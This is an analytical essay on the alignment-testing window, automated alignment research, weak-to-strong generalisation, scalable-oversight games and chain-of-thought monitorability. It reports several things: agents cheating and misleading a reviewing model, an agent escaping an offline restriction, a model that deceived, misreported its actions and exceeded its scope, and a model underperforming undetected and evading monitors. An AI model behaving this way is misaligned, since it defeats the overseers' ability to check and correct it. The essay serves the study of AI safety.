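The most ambitious use of the window is to have AI do the alignment research. In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced that OpenAI would pursue a goal they called "superalignment" by trying to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then running it on a very large scale. This needs the kind of system the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described, which is capable enough to make a real difference to safety research but not yet able to overpower humanity.

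*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 forum post, explains how such a plan might work. It replies to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers would first train AI agents on research tasks that take a human expert about 12 months, where people can still check whether the agents follow instructions. They would then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system would build a more capable one, and so on, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

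The plan requires that building a trustworthy 24-month system be only a 12-month task. The post suggests two ways this could be possible. Many 12-month agents could work together to judge a single 24-month agent, or they could give it problems whose answers they already have. For example, they could ask it to forecast historical events whose outcomes it doesn't know, then check its forecasts against what happened.

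The post also describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the best researchers run at ten times human speed, doing 100,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year. But each copy would have only ten years of sequential thinking per calendar year, or about seven in an eight-month crossing, and experiments would take as long as before. The post mentions this limit and says that AI systems might gain a little more time by arranging a pause.

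Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued against the general idea in their book, writing that an AI able to solve alignment "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy", and that a human-level AI couldn't solve the problem. The post's author disagrees about how capable the first system has to be, and thinks agents that people can trust with one-year research tasks would be enough. Developers might have to run thousands of them together, which would make the group smarter than any genius, but the author doubts that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

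Several commenters thought the post assumed what it had to prove. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. People can check whether a program works, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change makes an AI safer or just better at avoiding oversight. Another recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned only to look as if it was holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. The worry is that AIs doing research will likewise learn to write alignment plans that only look good.

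The author replied that people only have to get the first trustworthy AI researcher right, because each generation of AI can check the next. This makes the problem smaller, but people still have to build and check that first researcher after AI becomes capable of the work and before misaligned systems become capable of taking over. The author acknowledges in the post that agents might already be scheming by the time they can do hard research. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that nobody knows how hard the problem is and nobody has tried this method before, so it may be difficult to tell whether the plan is working.

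### Anthropic's automated researchers

There is now some evidence about how much of this work AI can do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, asked how alignment can keep up when AI models contribute to the development of their successors. A second study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, the procedure was roughly this:

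1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five other agents each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agents used approved methods to train a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. It disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
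6. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. If training raises a model's result from 40% to 70%, the method has closed half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the test scores, so a method that makes no progress on one test gets zero overall.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. They also helped on a safety test that the agents had never seen, in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that the agents had tuned on only one safety test didn't carry over to others.

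The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which people submitted ideas. It took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

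The comparison favours the agents, which could test and revise their methods, while each person had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Anthropic's figures for deception, 85% of the gap closed by agents and 20% by humans, compare the agents' winning methods with the average human proposal. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, and conclude that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

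They also tried something closer to the plan of aligning successors, by having a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the two models were only 2 points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, at 156 and 158. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the stronger model was about seven weeks of progress ahead.

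The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewing model about a plan that broke the rules. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. The researchers caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, and they warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

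An earlier version of the report was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which describes the result better. All ten problems already had tests, so the agents could tell at once whether a change had helped. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is much riskier where success depends on fallible human judgment, because errors can then pass unnoticed. One such problem is detecting a system that schemes only when it has a real chance to take over. The study also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

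Its most relevant warning for the testing window is that alignment could keep improving but fall behind capabilities, where developers get feedback more easily. The agents could try so many ideas because each took only half an hour to train. Harder failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

### Six rounds of tests

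Suppose the range from a middling professional to the best one is 3 OOMs, between the earlier estimates of 2.5 for staff at a leading AI company and 4.2 for a large profession. If developers stop after every half OOM to look for misaligned behaviour, change the training and check whether the change worked, they get six rounds of tests. At 1.2 OOMs per year, the rounds are 0.5 ÷ 1.2 = 0.42 years apart, or about five months.

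| What happens to progress | OOMs per year | Time between rounds | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research (Greenblatt's forecast) | 6 | 1 month | 6 months |
| AI triples the pace of software progress | 2.2 | just under 3 months | 16 months |
| Current pace | 1.2 | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| Training compute stops growing, software improves threefold per year | 0.5 | 12 months | 6 years |

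Every row has six rounds of testing in theory, but in practice a round takes a minimum amount of time. If that minimum is four months, developers at the current pace finish each round a month before the next system is ready. At 6 OOMs per year, the next system is ready after a month, so developers who don't wait for the tests complete only one round in the whole six months.

Automated researchers could shorten some parts of each round, but not all of them. If a failure shows up only after a system has worked on its own for a week, researchers could run four such experiments in sequence in one month, or about 21 in five months. They could run many more in parallel, but that helps less when they need one result to decide what to try next.

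Developers get fewer rounds of testing if the range is narrow, and less time for each round if progress is fast. On Greenblatt's SD model, going from the 1,000th-best professional to the best takes 1.4 OOMs, enough for only two full rounds and most of a third. Developers could get more rounds by testing after every quarter of an OOM, but neighbouring systems would then be so similar that success on one would be weaker evidence about much more capable systems. So even when progress is slow, a narrow range leaves fewer clearly different levels of ability at which to find out whether a method keeps working.

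### Pausing and pacing

All of this assumes that developers start on the next half OOM as soon as they can, but OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. After its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. In September, according to Mint, an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more precautions.

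That same month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In this case, tests found misalignment in a powerful system, and the developer held the system back at a commercial cost.

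Developers do sometimes pause, but these pauses did little to lengthen the window. Two weeks is about a tenth of the five months between rounds. Withholding a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one. By November, Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

Amodei's proposal is more ambitious. He wants to slow the growth of capabilities, without halting AI development, so that work on alignment, testing and interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI models) has time to catch up. The Indian Express quotes him as writing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

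In the illustration with six rounds, an extra year at the current pace would increase the time between rounds from five months to seven, and two extra years would increase it to nine. If automated AI research sped progress up to 6 OOMs per year, the window would shrink to 6 months. Two years of pacing would then only offset the acceleration, by lengthening the window to 30 months and putting the rounds five months apart again.

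Amodei proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the proposal but President Trump rejected it. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

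Others think it asks for too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence leads other companies to race too.

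Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees about how much time people need. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing some of the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, American companies probably couldn't slow down long enough without an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate such an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but as slowly as the US could without losing its lead.

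## Do alignment results from human-level systems hold for stronger ones?

A short testing window does little harm if alignment results carry over from weaker systems to much stronger ones. If they don't, developers have to test again at every new level of ability, and a short window leaves too little time for that.

If developers keep building while a round of tests runs, the results would have to hold for systems stronger than the one tested. Suppose again, as in the illustration with six rounds, that each round takes at least four months. After four months at the current pace of 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute per year, the newest system would be 0.4 OOMs ahead of the tested one. The gap would be 0.7 OOMs if AI tripled the pace of software progress, and 2 OOMs at the 6 OOMs per year that Greenblatt forecasts for automated AI research. Shlegeris guessed that well-tested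 methods against reward hacking would probably hold for one more OOM, which would cover the gap at either of the slower paces but not at 6 OOMs per year.

Even with a long window, researchers still have to extrapolate, because alignment has to work on the first system that could take over. They can study the problem without such a system by having a weak supervisor oversee a stronger model that is still safe to work with. Methods that weaker supervisors, human or machine, use to check the work of stronger systems are called scalable oversight.

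### Non-experts as supervisors

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed practising on existing models that are, or could become, better than some people at a particular task. One such design is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of the people who grade the result:

1. Researchers choose a task at which the model could outperform non-experts but not experts.
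2. Non-experts try to get the best work they can out of the model, without help from the experts.
3. Experts grade the outcome.

For example, a model might answer questions about a scientific paper it has read in full, while its supervisors have seen only the abstract. People who have read the whole paper then judge whether the supervisors got good answers from the model.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this type. Participants answered exam questions from many academic subjects, and questions about long texts they had limited time to read. They could chat with an unreliable language model, and with its help they did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model alone. This is encouraging for such a simple method, but the experiment tested whether people can catch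 a model's mistakes, and catching deliberate deception may be much harder.

A wide human range makes sandwiching more useful. In chess, a beginner rated 800 could supervise a program rated 1800, and the best grandmasters could still grade its moves because they are about 1,000 points stronger than the program. If the supervisor were a professional rated 2200, a program halfway to the human record would be only about 340 points stronger than its supervisor. Researchers can recruit beginners, so a wide population range helps even if the trained range is narrow. They can also test a method with progressively weaker supervisors to see how quickly it gets worse as the gap grows.

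The width of the range also limits how long these experiments remain possible. On Greenblatt's figures, AI takes about 3.5 years to go from the median professional to the best, so a median professional could supervise for about that long. The 1,000th-best professional could supervise for 1.2 to 1.9 years. Once AI passes the best professional, no expert is good enough to grade the work, except on tasks where people can check the answer in some other way.

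### Small models as supervisors

Researchers can create larger gaps by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which shows the best it can do. The measure of success is

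**gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)**

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that merely imitates its supervisor recovers none of it. Researchers hope that a large model has already learned to do the task in its initial training, so the supervisor only has to show it which task to do.

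The models spanned 7 OOMs of training compute. That is wider than the 4.2 OOMs between the median and best professional on Greenblatt's SD model, though at a lower level of ability.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | over 20% even across very large gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | recovers more | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
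| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | recovers less | going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | little change | extra training without labels |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the results don't support a single rule for extrapolating to larger gaps between them. Taken alone, the language tests suggest that larger gaps would be no problem, but the chess puzzles suggest the opposite. Results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

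Of the methods tested, the one that most improved results on the language tests reinforced the student's own answers even where they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students.

In the chess puzzle experiments, the small model trained a somewhat larger one, which trained a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This resembles the plan of having each generation of AI align the next. The method clearly helped in chess, but only a little in preliminary language tests and not at all with preferences.

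The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did, which surprised the researchers.

This may not hold for superhuman systems with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that such systems will probably model human thinking in detail, so they may imitate human errors more easily than a large model imitates a small model's errors. Today's models have also trained on a great deal of text by people who are good at these tasks. No human text shows superhuman performance, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

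### Later work on weak supervisors

Several later experiments agree with the chess result that larger gaps between supervisor and student are harder to overcome. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when supervisor and student both had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than when the supervisor had 1.5 billion. But a large gap doesn't always prevent good results. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters supplied the preference labels for training students 14 and 28 times its size. On four sets of questions, the students' answers beat a baseline 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for students trained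 on human labels. Another model judged the answers, and the small model had itself learned from human labels, so this doesn't show that human labels are unnecessary.

Other work addresses the student's copying of the supervisor's mistakes. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that removing wrong labels can backfire, because the remaining questions are worse and the student does poorly on hard ones. They improved both the labels and the questions, and recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models on mathematics. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to predict which questions the student can already answer, so that the student relies on the supervisor only for the others. The classifier was trained on one set of questions but also worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulty levels.

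The theory gives some reason for caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and what the training rewards. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines three common strategies, including brief training on the weak supervisor's labels, and argues that none meets the paper's criteria for success. Brief training, for example, doesn't reliably lead to the right answer however much data there is, because the student's initial knowledge and the supervisor's labels both contain systematic errors that generally don't cancel out when the two are combined.

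*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a supervisor that is right 70% of the time could train a student that starts at 60% to reach 75%. It suggests this is possible because the two know different things. If so, a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student has less to teach it.

AI agents have produced the most direct evidence on whether a method carries over from small models to a large one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked with a supervisor model of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap in judging chatbot answers. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic, their best method also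 recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code, while the second-best made results in code worse.

The team then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic suspects that the trial was at fault, since it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. But the agents had also exploited features of the particular models and data they worked with. For example, one agent had the student ignore its supervisor and pick the most common answer to each mathematics problem. The methods in Chen and colleagues' later study did better, and still worked on somewhat larger models.

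Knowledge of what goes wrong may carry over to stronger models even when a method doesn't. *CritICL* (2026) compares the kinds of mistakes that models of different sizes make. In the Qwen family, a model with 1.5 billion parameters shared seven of its ten most common kinds of mistake with one 48 times larger. Their rankings of mistakes had a correlation of 0.79, which rose to 0.91 when the researchers pooled several small models. This supports learning about strong models from weak ones, but only for ordinary errors and within one family. If scheming begins only in very capable systems, studying the mistakes of small models won't reveal it.

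### Oversight as a game

None of these experiments involves a system that is trying to get past its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treating oversight as a game between two players. The Guard tries to catch or stop the Houdini, which is usually the more capable player. Each language model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating in each.

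The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by users' votes on which of two answers is better. They expected three stages. A toddler loses every game of chess, so being a slightly smarter toddler doesn't help. Above some minimum, more general ability brings a higher rating in the game. Eventually the player reaches a ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. With general ability g, the rating in the game is

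E(g) = E₁ + α × (g − g₁) between g₁ and g₂

Below g₁, the rating stays at E₁. Between g₁ and g₂ it rises with slope α, so a player gains α points in the game for each point of general ability. Above g₂ it stays constant.

They fitted the curves as follows:

1. They recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.
2. They chose the ratings under which Elo's formula best predicts those results.
3. They fitted four shapes to the ratings: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and a line with both.
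4. They kept the shape with the lowest value of 2(k − ln L), where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the likelihood of the data. A plateau adds one parameter, so it has to raise ln L by more than 1 to be worth including.

In a simple counting game, players add between 1 and 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The results showed all three stages, with some deviations among the weaker models. The researchers then studied four games meant to resemble oversight.

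| Game | The Guard's task | What happened as general ability rose |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer among them by talking and voting | Both sides improved, Guards faster |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds of argument | Judges improved, debaters didn't |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program hides a deliberate fault | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster |
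| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did |

In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those from weaker models. Once all models can write working backdoors, this advantage should stop growing, so extending the slope in a straight line may exaggerate the danger from stronger systems in this game. In Wargames, a straight line could understate the danger. If the Houdinis' flat line is a lower plateau, they will start to improve at some level of ability that the experiment didn't reach.

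### Chains of overseers

In nested oversight, a trusted model checks one that is somewhat stronger. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Using more steps makes each check easier but adds chances to fail.

Suppose the strongest system is G points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both sides' ratings in the game. If a Guard has a lead of b points over a Houdini of equal general ability, the chance that n equal steps all succeed is

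P = (1 + 10^((G/n − b)/400))^(−n)

The next table applies this to a gap of 400 points.

| Guard's lead at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

In this example, the Guard's lead matters far more than the number of steps. Engels and colleagues found more generally that splitting the gap into more steps helps as the gap grows if the game favors the Guard, but that a single step is best if it favors the Houdini.

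In the paper's own games, the estimated success rate of oversight at a gap of 400 points was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These estimates use the fitted lines and the best number of steps up to 20. The rates fall further for stronger systems. The rate for Debate is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

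These rates are calculated, since the researchers played only single steps. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points, so the result for a 400-point gap depends on extending the lines beyond the data. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one overseer misses may make the next overseer less reliable.

The games are simple too. The models deceived each other because they were instructed to, and a simulated escape differs from a real one. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, while real attacks can spread across several files. In Debate, advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge instead of exposing each other's errors. The percentages therefore measure how these models did in these games, and aren't estimates of how often people would lose control of a real system.

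However, the reliabilities of the checks multiply in any chain. If each system in the illustration with six rounds had to check the next, and each check were 95% reliable, all six would succeed 74% of the time, compared with 94% if each were 99% reliable. A narrow range might need fewer checks, but only if each one still worked across a similar gap.

### Reading a model's reasoning

One safety method recently became less effective from one system to the next. Developers can have a monitor read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out, for signs of deception or sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, reports that this is harder with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Gizmodo quotes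 the model's safety documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

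Other safety results improved. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, and it stayed within its authorised scope more reliably. But if the flags depend partly on monitors that read the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which people told the model to evade, so it shows Astra's ability to evade more than its tendency to do so. OpenAI takes the trend seriously and says developers need ways to audit alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought.

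Greater ability may not be the only cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. A monitor that worked on every earlier system could then fail on the next one even if that system were no more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.
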